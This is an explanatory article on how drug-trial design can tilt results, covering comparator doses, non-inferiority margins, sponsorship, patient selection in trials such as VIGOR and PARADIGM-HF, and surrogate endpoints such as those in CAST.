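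Painkiller trials may show the opposite problem, a comparator dose that is too high. Companies promoted COX-2 inhibitors, such as rofecoxib and celecoxib, as gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. *Randomized controlled trials of COX-2 inhibitors* expressed the doses in published trials as multiples of the "defined daily dose", a standard unit based on a drug's usual maintenance dose. In rofecoxib trials, the median dose was one unit for rofecoxib and two for the older drugs. In celecoxib trials, it was two units for both celecoxib and the older drugs. Because high doses of the older drugs cause more stomach damage, the rofecoxib trials may have overstated the new drug's advantage. But the defined daily dose is a unit for comparing drugs, not a recommended dose, so two units may be a normal dose for arthritis.

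How quickly the dose rises can also matter. Doctors have to increase risperidone, clozapine and sertindole in steps, whereas patients can start olanzapine at an effective dose. If the steps take two weeks, patients on risperidone in a six-week trial get the full dose for only four weeks, while those on olanzapine get it for all six. A short trial therefore partly measures how soon each drug reaches its full dose. Raising the dose faster would shorten the delay but could cause more side effects, and Heres and colleagues acknowledge that a schedule fair to both drugs is hard to find.

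### The wrong form of the right drug

A suitable drug at a suitable dose can still fail if little of it reaches the bloodstream. In *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999) set out to combine trials that compared the antifungal drugs fluconazole and amphotericin B in cancer patients whose shortage of white blood cells left them vulnerable to infection. In these trials, 79% of the patients assigned to amphotericin B were to take it by mouth, although the body absorbs the oral form poorly and it was not an established treatment. In trials of amphotericin B against a placebo, by contrast, 86% of the patients were in studies that gave it intravenously.

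Three large trials, with 43% of the patients, also had a third arm that received nystatin, a drug that specialists regarded as ineffective for such patients. The trial reports combined the results for nystatin and amphotericin B and compared the total with fluconazole. Suppose that 10% of patients on amphotericin B develop a fungal infection, 15% on fluconazole and 20% on nystatin. If the arms are equal in size, the combined rate for amphotericin B and nystatin is 15%, so fluconazole appears to do as well as the drugs it is compared with, even though it did worse than amphotericin B. According to *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*, an earlier account of the same problem, two of the three trial reports themselves described nystatin as a poor drug.

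Johansen and Gøtzsche asked the investigators and fluconazole's manufacturer for details that would settle their questions but did not get them. Across 13 trials, fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects, and in three others nystatin did no better than a placebo. Most of the amphotericin B was given orally, so the first result is weak evidence of how fluconazole compares with the standard treatment.

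The same manufacturer, Pfizer, later sponsored a trial of its newer drug voriconazole against amphotericin B in patients with invasive *Aspergillus* infections. In *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole*, Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006) criticised the trial for not requiring two precautions with amphotericin B: the medication doctors usually give beforehand to reduce reactions to the infusion, and the fluids and salts that protect the kidneys. Treatment was planned for 84 days, but patients on voriconazole received it for 77 days on average, and those on amphotericin B for 10. The critics thought this difference made a meaningful comparison impossible.

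Few readers seem to have noticed. In a random sample of articles that cited the trial, Jørgensen and colleagues found 18 that discussed its main conclusions. None of the 18 criticised the design, and only one mentioned that others had raised concerns about the unequal length of treatment.

### How much worse is "not inferior"?

A company may choose a non-inferiority trial because its drug is easier to take than an existing one, though perhaps no more effective. After the trial, statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference between the two drugs that are compatible with the data. The new drug passes if even the worst value in that range is within the non-inferiority margin.

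Suppose an established schizophrenia drug lowers PANSS scores by 10 points more than a placebo, which *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* gives as the average for the newer drugs. A company runs a trial with 200 patients in each arm, and the standard deviation of patients' changes in score is 20 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 3.9 points either side of the observed difference between the arms.

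Suppose the new drug has only half the effect of the old one, so patients who take it end up 5 points worse off. If the trial finds exactly this difference, the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points worse. With a margin of 10 points, the company can call its drug non-inferior, even though the interval excludes zero and the drug is therefore significantly worse than the old one.

The table gives the probability that a drug passes at each margin. A margin of zero turns the trial into an ordinary test of whether the new drug is better.

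| True quality of the new drug | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old drug | 99.9% | 71% | 2.5% |
| Half the old drug's effect | 71% | 2.5% | Almost 0% |
| No better than placebo | 2.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With the widest margin, a drug with half the effect has a good chance of passing. But a sponsor may have an honest reason to prefer a wide margin, because a narrow one requires a larger, more expensive trial. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed. To give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, the sponsor needs about 85 patients per arm with a margin of 10 points and about 340 with a margin of 5.

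In a non-inferiority trial, an inadequate dose of the comparator can make a weak drug look adequate, even if the margin is strict. Suppose the margin is 5 points, but the trial uses a dose of the old drug that gives only half its usual benefit. A new drug with half the old one's normal effect would then match the comparator, and its chance of passing would rise from 2.5% to 71%. A superiority trial offers some protection, because the new drug must still do better than the comparator.

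Heres and colleagues objected to two trials that counted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of the comparator's effect. The trials measured this effect as the fall in symptom scores during treatment, but scores also fall in patients who take a placebo. If scores fall by 25 points on the comparator and 15 on a placebo, a new drug that achieves 60% of the comparator's effect does no better than the placebo. If they fall by 20 and 10 points, the threshold is 12 points, so the new drug needs only a fifth of the comparator's advantage over placebo.

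One of the two trials, sponsored by ziprasidone's maker, compared ziprasidone with amisulpride in patients with mainly negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal. The amisulpride group took 100 to 200 mg a day, which suits negative symptoms but is too low for positive ones, such as hallucinations. The report that Heres and colleagues read did not show how severe the patients' positive symptoms had been at the start, so readers could not tell whether the dose was fair. Even so, amisulpride did better on one measure, with fewer patients dropping out because their treatment was not working.

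### How often sponsors pass

Non-inferiority trials nearly always succeed when a company pays for them. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trial reports published in 2011 and selected those that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies had funded 182 of the 319 selected trials, and these included 82% of all the patients. Only three of the 182 were funded jointly by two companies that each owned one of the treatments.

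The researchers called a result favourable if the experimental treatment met the trial's own criterion on at least one main outcome. Results were favourable in 68% of superiority trials and 88% of non-inferiority or equivalence trials. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding, and 3.2 times as high with a non-inferiority or equivalence design. Of the 57 trials that had both, 55 were favourable. The totals imply that 20 of the other 28 non-inferiority or equivalence trials (71%) were favourable.

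Much of the success rate of 55 in 57 could be legitimate, even though it looks suspicious. If every sponsor's drug were exactly as good as its comparator and every trial had 90% power, about 51 of the 57 trials would pass. Companies may also leave failed trials unpublished, and Flacco and colleagues studied only published ones. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a sponsor's drug is "not inferior" unless they also know the margin, the comparator and its dose.

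Trials of arthritis drugs had shown a similar pattern two decades earlier. *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon et al., 1994) reviewed randomised trials published between 1987 and 1990, using assessors who did not know which drug belonged to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's drug was comparable to the alternative in 40 of the 56 trials associated with a manufacturer, superior in 16 and inferior in none. The data usually supported claims of superior efficacy, but they justified claims of lower toxicity in only 12 of the 22 trials that made them. In 19 of those 22, the drug described as less toxic was the manufacturer's. There were too few independent trials for comparison, so these figures cannot show how much of the pattern came from sponsorship.

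Even a failed non-inferiority trial can end in a favourable conclusion. Pfizer sponsored another trial of voriconazole, in cancer patients with unexplained fever, and the drug missed the non-inferiority criterion that the investigators had set in advance. The abstract still called it "a suitable alternative". FDA staff pointed out in a letter to the journal that voriconazole was significantly inferior under the planned analysis. Jørgensen and colleagues found that, of 15 later articles that discussed the trial's main conclusions, 7 noted its failure to show non-inferiority and 5 accepted the conclusion. Readers thus noticed the missed margin more often than the poor treatment of the comparison group in the *Aspergillus* trial.

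### Patients and reporting in the schizophrenia trials

Heres and colleagues also looked at who entered the trials. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs appeared, so some recruits may already have tried it without success. Suppose each of two drugs helps 60% of patients, and response to one does not predict response to the other. If the older drug has already failed a third of the recruits, it will help only 40% of the patients assigned to it, while the new one will help 60%. Trial reports seldom stated whether the trials had excluded such patients.

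In some studies, only patients who responded in the first weeks continued into a longer phase. That is reasonable in a study of relapse, but in a study of how well patients respond, it makes later averages hard to interpret. Other trials used long batteries of cognitive tests, and one research group corrected for the number of tests in one study but not in a similar one.

Reports often gave favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a short sentence at the end, or left them out. When patients dropped out, researchers could either analyse only those who remained or use each dropout's last score as the final one, and some reports emphasised whichever method gave a significant difference. One abstract gave the statistical significance of a difference in side effects that favoured the sponsor's drug, but not of the differences that counted against it. Companies also presented the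 same trial at several conferences with different first authors, so one result could look like several independent ones.

### Did these choices decide the results?

Heres and colleagues called their analysis speculative and said there was "no proof" that the features they identified had influenced the results. Only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show whether it had. They considered most of the features subtle and did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. They also praised the technical quality of many industry trials. The nine trials in their collection without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and some were too small to detect realistic differences.

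The pooled data suggest that the abstracts exaggerated the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, by some of the same researchers, used a prespecified primary outcome, the total PANSS score. It detected no effect of sponsorship except in comparisons of clozapine with risperidone, and leaving out the company-sponsored trials did not change its main findings. In two trials sponsored by aripiprazole's maker, olanzapine did better than aripiprazole by 5 points. Much of the pattern in the 30 abstracts may therefore have come from which results their authors chose to highlight. The evidence against an effect of dose is weaker. The researchers warned that their method had little power to detect such influences, and a meta-analysis cannot correct for doses that the trials did not test.

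A large trial without a company sponsor offers another check. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of SINO (Schizophrenia in Non-Occidental Participants), in which 32 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 3,067 patients to one of seven drugs for six weeks. The report describes the trial as independent of industry, and *Schizophrenia* (Freudenreich, 2026), a commentary for clinicians, confirms that it had no industry funding. Stefan Leucht, one of the two researchers who had searched the earlier trials for bias, co-wrote the SINO report.

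In SINO, olanzapine and risperidone reduced symptoms more than aripiprazole, quetiapine and ziprasidone, by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points. Neither did significantly better than haloperidol or perphenazine, two much older drugs. This ranking broadly agrees with the earlier meta-analysis and has no circle in which each drug beats the next. The drugs ranked differently on side effects. Olanzapine caused the most weight gain. *Psychiatric News' Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* reports that 95% of patients on risperidone had raised levels of the hormone prolactin, against 10% on aripiprazole.

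According to *Longitudinal trajectory analysis of antipsychotic response in patients with schizophrenia* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which appears to describe the same trial, each drug's maximum permitted dose had to be high enough to reach the target range from an international consensus study, so no manufacturer's drug was capped below its target range. Doctors had two weeks to adjust the dose. SINO still had limitations. The assessors did not know which drug each patient was taking, but the patients and their psychiatrists did. All the participants were Han Chinese and aged 18 to 45, and the trial left out clozapine.

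Independent funding does not end arguments about doses either. CATIE, an earlier American trial that no drug company ran, also found olanzapine relatively effective. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, critics replied that patients had received higher doses of olanzapine than of the other drugs, and that quetiapine and ziprasidone might have been underdosed.

Companies can also win often for innocent reasons. A firm that has seen its drug's early trial results will tend to pay for a large comparison only if it expects to do well. This selection can explain a high success rate, but not why two rival companies, comparing the same two drugs, each find their own better. On any one measure, at most one drug can be better. Both companies could be right if they measured different things. Olanzapine's maker might emphasise symptoms and a competitor weight gain, and each could report a true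 advantage. Heres and colleagues questioned the value of a trial of weight gain when doctors already know which drug causes more of it.

Uncertainty about doses is another innocent explanation. Evidence that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day emerged only in the mid-1990s, after the drug had gone on sale, so the designers of the earliest trials probably did not have it. Many trials followed the dose range in the rival manufacturer's package insert. The best dose of haloperidol was still in doubt in 2006, even though doctors had used the drug for decades. However, the designers of later trials that still allowed 12 mg of risperidone had less excuse.

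Heres and colleagues proposed that the sponsor ask the rival manufacturer to suggest the dose range and escalation schedule for its own drug. The rival knows its drug best and has an incentive to make it perform well. If the rival declined, outside experts could set the doses, and the trial report would name those experts.

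## Choosing the patients

Even if a trial compares two drugs at fair doses, the result depends on who takes them. The protocol lists the conditions a person must meet to enter the trial and those that keep a person out. Investigators often exclude people who are old, have other illnesses or take other medicines. They have good reasons, since an untried drug is more likely to harm frail patients, and other illnesses make its effect harder to see. But the people they exclude may be the ones who later take the drug.

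### A true average for the wrong people

A trial measures an average. If patients fall into groups that respond differently, then

average effect = sum over all groups of (group's share of patients × effect in that group).

Suppose a new painkiller lowers pain by 10 points on a 100-point scale in patients with healthy kidneys, but by 2 points in patients with kidney disease, who tolerate only a low dose. A trial that admits only patients with healthy kidneys correctly finds a benefit of 10 points, and a second team using the same entry rules would find the same. If 60% of the patients whom doctors later treat have kidney disease, the average benefit in practice is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points.

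*Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, a report on a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs in unusually healthy and well-educated volunteers, defends its results by arguing that leaving a group out matters only if the drug affects that group differently. But even a drug that reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion prevents more events in people whose risk is high.

*What Type of Patients Did PARAGON-HF Select?* (2020) applied the entry rules of a large drug trial to 427 ordinary heart-failure patients and found that only about 170 would have qualified. Over a median of nearly four years, 38.2% of those eligible went into hospital with heart failure or died of heart disease, compared with 17.1% of patients who did not meet the entry requirements and 48.8% of those with a condition that ruled them out. A drug that cut every patient's risk by a fifth would prevent 7.6 events per 100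 eligible patients, but 6.3 per 100 in the whole group. The benefit measured in the trial would be too high for the average patient and too low for the sickest, provided they could tolerate the drug.

### Vioxx and the missing heart patients

The error was more serious with rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck wanted to show that the drug caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds than the older painkiller naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the resulting trial, VIGOR, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The investigators excluded people who took aspirin, which helps prevent heart attacks, and people who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the previous year.

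The epidemiologist Psaty (2004) told a US Senate committee that, based on the results, 1,000 patients treated with rofecoxib for a year would have 24 fewer stomach events (about 8 of them severe) and 6 more heart attacks than 1,000 patients treated with naproxen.

Bombardier and colleagues pointed out that about 4% of the patients had a history of heart disease or stroke for which the FDA's criteria called for aspirin, but were not taking it. These patients had 38% of the heart attacks, and among the other patients the difference between the drugs was not significant. A reader could conclude that the danger was confined to a few people who should have been on aspirin.

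Editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had omitted three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. At least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The table gives the full counts and the excess they imply.

| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Excess per 1,000 patient-years |
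|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin indicated | 8 in 105 patient-years | 0 in 102 | 76 |
| Aspirin not indicated | 12 in 2,593 | 4 in 2,597 | 3 |
| All | 20 in 2,698 | 4 in 2,699 | 6 |

All three missing heart attacks belonged in the second row and raised its relative risk from 2.25 to 3. The difference in that row was still not statistically significant, but 16 heart attacks are too few to rule out a large effect.

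The omission was a reporting fault that a check of the records could uncover. The entry rules would have been a problem even with complete data, because they let in few of the patients most at risk. Patients for whom aspirin was indicated made up 4% of the trial but accounted for about half of the excess heart attacks, since 0.04 × 76 and 0.96 × 3 are both about 3. In one study that Psaty cites, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. If they and the other users responded like the two groups in VIGOR, the excess would be 0.42 × 76 + 0.58 × 3, or about 34 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, which is more than the 24 stomach events avoided.

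This estimate is rough because it rests on eight heart attacks, VIGOR used twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and many heart patients take aspirin, which might offset some of the risk. But heart attacks were about eight times as common among naproxen users in the community as among those in VIGOR, so Psaty had good reason to warn that in higher-risk patients, the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib might outnumber the stomach events it prevented.

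Whitstock, Pearce and colleagues (2011), in *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*, examined 14 rofecoxib studies and found that the efficacy trials had consistently excluded people with various vascular diseases. Such patients were common among the drug's users. Of 38,010 people prescribed it in Western Australia between January 2003 and its withdrawal in September 2004, 67% were also taking cardiovascular medicines. Those medicines treat conditions ranging from mild high blood pressure to severe heart disease, so the trials would not have excluded all of these people.

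Before the trial, Merck's scientists discussed which patients to include. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* reports that Alise Reicin, who later co-authored the VIGOR paper, proposed in 1997 to exclude people at high cardiovascular risk so that differences between the drugs "would not be evident". The Sun Journal reported that a plaintiff's lawyer in a court case cited another message from that year. In it, Merck researcher Briggs Morrison argued for letting patients take aspirin, because without it more clots would occur and "kill" the drug.

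VIGOR, by contrast, excluded aspirin users, which probably made the heart risk easier to see. But this also protected the stomach result Merck wanted, because aspirin itself damages the stomach. In another Merck study that Psaty describes, 16.1% of patients on rofecoxib and low-dose aspirin developed ulcers, almost the same as the 17.1% on ibuprofen, an older painkiller. Excluding recent heart patients, however, could only weaken the heart-attack signal.

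### Did rofecoxib cause heart attacks, or did naproxen prevent them?

VIGOR had no placebo arm, which is understandable in a long trial of people who need pain relief. The excess of heart attacks in the rofecoxib group could therefore mean that rofecoxib caused them, that naproxen prevented them in the comparison group, or both. Merck favoured the second explanation, and the article described the result as a reduction in risk with naproxen.

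The size of the difference makes that explanation unlikely. Psaty notes that Merck's scientists had expected aspirin to reduce heart attacks by 25 to 30%, and that observational studies suggested a reduction of 15 to 20% for naproxen. If naproxen prevented 30% of heart attacks and rofecoxib had no effect, patients on rofecoxib would have about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. The full data showed five times as many. Naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain that difference.

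Adding the three omitted heart attacks raised the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk from 1.39 to 1.68. A 30% protective effect, which had been just compatible with the data, could no longer account for the result.

A later placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe, provided more direct evidence. It tested whether rofecoxib prevented the return of benign bowel tumours. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.48 for those on placebo. Merck then withdrew the drug.

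### Removing patients who cannot tolerate the drug

Investigators can also select patients by giving them the drug before the trial proper begins. During this run-in period, those who suffer side effects or stop taking their pills drop out, and the investigators randomise only the rest.

PARADIGM-HF, a trial sponsored by Novartis, compared the company's heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan with enalapril, an established treatment. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients could enter only if they had taken a stable dose of enalapril or a similar drug for at least four weeks. They then went through two run-in periods. All of them took enalapril for about two weeks, and those who tolerated it took sacubitril-valsartan for another four to six weeks.

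Of the 10,521 patients who began, 1,102 left during the first period and 977 during the second. Just over half of those who left did so because of side effects or other adverse events. The investigators randomised the remaining 8,442. Over a median of 27 months, 21.8% of the patients on sacubitril-valsartan died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 26.5% of those on enalapril.

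In NEJM's online discussion *Perspectives on PARADIGM-HF* (2014), doctors disagreed about whether the run-in was fair. Milton Packer, one of the trial's leaders, argued that it imitated ordinary practice, in which patients who cannot tolerate a drug stop taking it, and said that the FDA had strongly supported it. Vinay Prasad, a critic of the trial, replied that doctors want to know which drug to start with. To find out, investigators would randomise patients at the outset and let them switch if necessary. In his view, PARADIGM-HF instead tested whether patients who had tolerated both drugs should stay on the new one or go back to the old one. The answer is more useful for a patient already doing well on enalapril than for one who is newly diagnosed.

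John McMurray, the trial's other leader, gave another reason for the run-in. Regulators needed to know that patients in the enalapril arm were getting a dose proven to save lives, and the run-in selected people who could tolerate it. A run-in can therefore guard against an underdosed comparator. Prasad still thought the enalapril dose was too low compared with the dose of valsartan, one of the new drug's two ingredients. Packer answered that patients had averaged 18.9 mg of enalapril a day, slightly more than in the early trial Prasad held up as a model, which had a 40 mg target.

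The run-in probably did not create the benefit. The difference of 4.7 percentage points applies to the 80% of patients who stayed. If the 20% who left would have gained nothing from the new drug, the average benefit among everyone who began the run-in would be 3.8 points. That average would fall to zero only if those who left would have done 19 points worse on sacubitril-valsartan than on enalapril.

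According to a summary in ReachMD's *Literature*, Desai, Solomon and colleagues also concluded that the exclusions had not affected the size of the benefit (*Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization*, 2016). Two of the researchers worked for Novartis at the time of the trial. The patients who left tended to have lower blood pressure, weaker kidneys and more advanced heart failure, and nobody knows how they would have fared after randomisation. Some indirect evidence is reassuring, however. Patients whose blood pressure fell too low during the run-in but who stayed in the trial benefited about as much as the others, according to the review *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure*.

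The trial is a poorer guide to side effects. During the second run-in, 547 of 9,419 patients (5.8%) left because of adverse events, and the comparison between the arms excludes them. Among those who remained, 14.0% on sacubitril-valsartan had symptoms of low blood pressure, against 9.2% on enalapril. The commentary *Paradigm-HF* therefore warns doctors to expect more intolerance in their own patients than the trial found. The enalapril run-in also removed people who could not tolerate enalapril, so the selection did not favor only sacubitril-valsartan.

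### Choosing likely responders

Some sponsors recruit the patients in whom a drug is most likely to show an effect, a practice called enrichment. They may choose people at high risk of the events the drug is meant to prevent, or people with a biological trait that makes them likely to respond to it.

The case for enrichment is largely arithmetical, because halving the average effect quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points in 40% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and the standard deviation is 20 points. The average benefit among all patients is 4 points, and a trial needs about 525 patients per arm for a 90% chance of detecting it. If a blood test identifies the responders, a trial that enrolls only them needs about 85 per arm. The larger trial would also expose about 315 people to the risk of side effects with no chance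 of benefit.

Enrichment does not mislead anyone if doctors use the same blood test and prescribe the drug only to patients who pass it, because the trial population then matches the treated population. If doctors prescribe the drug to everyone with the disease, the 10-point benefit shrinks to 4. The sponsor has an incentive to run the narrow trial and then seek the wide market, so a regulator has to look at the entry rules and the proposed label together.

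Limiting a later phase of a trial to patients who have already responded is a stronger form of selection. Heres and colleagues objected to it in some of the schizophrenia trials. Suppose drug A helps 60 of 100 patients and drug B helps 30 of 100, and 80% of those helped by either drug are still well a year later. A report on the continuation phase would show the two drugs as equal, at 80% each. But of the 100 patients who started each drug, 48 are still well on drug A and 24 on drug B.

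To study relapse, investigators can take patients who responded to a drug and randomly assign them to continue it or switch to a placebo. Suppose 40% of patients respond, and a year later 20% of those who continued have relapsed, compared with 50% of those who switched. Continuing the drug prevents 30 relapses per 100 responders, but only 12 per 100 patients who started treatment. Quoting the first figure to a patient who has never taken the drug would exaggerate its expected benefit.

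### St John's wort

Disputes over patient selection are hardest to settle when each side can find a real fault in the other's trials. Oostrom describes such a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort. A 1996 meta-analysis with no commercial sponsor concluded that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found St John's wort ineffective for major depression.

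The report of that trial, published in 2001, criticised earlier studies for comparing the herb with inadequate doses of antidepressants, and suggested that patients in those studies might have been able to guess which treatment they were taking. Critics replied that the patients in the Pfizer-backed trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates did not claim it worked for such patients.

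Both conclusions could be correct. If St John's wort helps people with mild depression but not those with severe depression, a sponsor can get either result by choosing whom to enrol. Pfizer had a commercial interest in a negative finding, but the criticism of the earlier doses could still be right. A fairer test would enrol enough people with mild and with severe depression to estimate the effect in each group, and would use a comparator dose that both sides had accepted beforehand.

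It is unclear how often sponsors gain from such choices. Oostrom compared psychiatric trials of the same pairs of drugs and found that trials with and without a sponsor's involvement had patients of similar average severity and a similar share of women. Patients in the sponsored trials were slightly older, though one would expect them to be younger if companies were seeking out the young and healthy. But her data did not cover patients' other illnesses or their willingness to keep taking the drug, the traits by which VIGOR and PARADIGM-HF selected their patients.

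## Choosing what to measure and for how long

A trial can compare the right drugs in the right patients and still mislead because of what it measures or when it stops. Patients care about how they feel, what they can do and how long they live. A drug may take years to change these outcomes, so sponsors often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials, of which 17% had a surrogate as their primary outcome. Only a third of the trials with a surrogate discussed whether it was valid.

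### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate is valid if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome does not guarantee this. People with severe bacterial infections tend to have high fevers, so fever predicts death, but a pill that lowers the fever without killing the bacteria will not save them.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the classic definition in 1989. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, gives his key criterion as

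λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t)).

Here Z is the treatment, S(t) is the patient's surrogate record up to time t, and λ_T is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs. Patients with the same surrogate record must therefore have the same risk of death whether they receive the drug or the comparator. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that the drug's effect on the surrogate change the average risk.

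Suppose that, whichever treatment patients receive, 20% of those whose tumours shrink die within a year, compared with 40% of the others. A drug that raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 30% to 50% then lowers deaths from 34% to 30%. But if the drug is also toxic enough to kill another 5 in every 100 patients, deaths reach 35%, which is above the original 34% even though more tumours have shrunk.

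The table sets out the main ways in which the criterion can fail. An arrow means "affects".

| Causal routes | What a surrogate trial shows |
|---|---|
| Drug → surrogate → outcome, and no other route | The drug's real effect (the criterion holds) |
| Disease → surrogate; disease → outcome; drug → surrogate only | A benefit that does not exist |
| Drug → surrogate → outcome; drug → side effect → outcome | The benefit without the harm |
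| Drug → outcome, bypassing the surrogate | No benefit, although there is one |

Few surrogates could meet Prentice's standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls probably unrealistic. Statisticians therefore collect trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks this evidence above a correlation between the two in individual patients, which ranks above a plausible biological explanation.

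*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes how Germany's institute for assessing treatments judges surrogates. The institute uses the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome it stands in for. It regards the surrogate as highly reliable if the correlation's entire confidence interval is at or above 0.85, and as invalid if the entire interval is at or below 0.70. According to the paper, researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug. That is difficult for a drug with a new mechanism, because there are no earlier trials of its class.

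Companies and assessors often don't calculate how a surrogate endpoint relates to the final outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. Only 2 of the 37 surrogate endpoints in these appraisals came with a numerical estimate of that relationship.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

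Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would save lives. A pilot study of 500 patients gave encouraging results but was too small to measure an effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then ran the full trial, CAST, which began enrolling patients in June 1987.

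The investigators first gave patients a drug and randomised only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the surrogate test. By the end of March 1989, they had randomised 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%) (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or 46 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

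Extra heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also killed people in some other way that the investigators could not explain. Non-fatal complications, such as fainting, were about equally common in both arms, so doctors watching their patients would have had little warning.

A publicly funded trial exposed the danger. Both drugs were already on sale, and their makers had little to gain from a trial that counted deaths.

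### How often surrogates overstate a benefit

CAST is an extreme case. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) covers a broader set of randomised trials, published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. It compares 84 trials that had a surrogate as their primary outcome with 101 matched trials that measured an outcome of direct importance to patients. Results favoured the treatment in 62% of the surrogate trials and 37% of the others.

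In trials with yes-or-no outcomes, treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.51 in surrogate trials and by 0.76 in the others. A patient's 20% risk would fall to 11% with the first figure and to 16% with the second.

Other differences between the trials may explain part of this gap. The surrogate trials were about half the size of the others, and more of them took place at a single centre. When Ciani and colleagues also adjusted for whether a trial had a single centre, the ratio between the two effects fell from 1.47 to 1.28 and was no longer statistically significant. A surrogate can be valid even if a drug affects it more than the outcome, because a drug often acts most strongly on whatever it changes first. But it is a mistake to assume that the outcome will improve as much as the surrogate did. Non-profit bodies use surrogates too, and sponsored more than half of the trials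 in each group.

Cancer drugs allow a more direct check, because later trials often report survival. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival Benefit* describes a study by Kim and Prasad (2015) of the 54 cancer drug approvals the FDA granted from 2008 to 2012. The agency based 36 of them on a surrogate, either tumour shrinkage or the time before the cancer progressed or returned. After a median of 4.4 years, randomised trials had shown that 5 of the 36 drugs lengthened life and had failed to show this for 18, while the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

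A cancer drug may lengthen survival even when its trial fails to show it. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) points out that patients in the control arm often receive the new drug once their cancer has progressed, which can hide a gain in survival. But it also notes that some drugs that delayed progression shortened patients' lives, most often when the delay was small or the drug was very toxic.

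### Approve first, confirm later

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves an unproven surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial confirms the benefit, and can withdraw the approval if it doesn't.

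A company can sell the drug while the confirmatory trial is running and may lose the approval when the trial ends, so it has little financial reason to hurry. Recruitment also becomes harder, since patients who can get the drug from their own doctor are less willing to risk a placebo.

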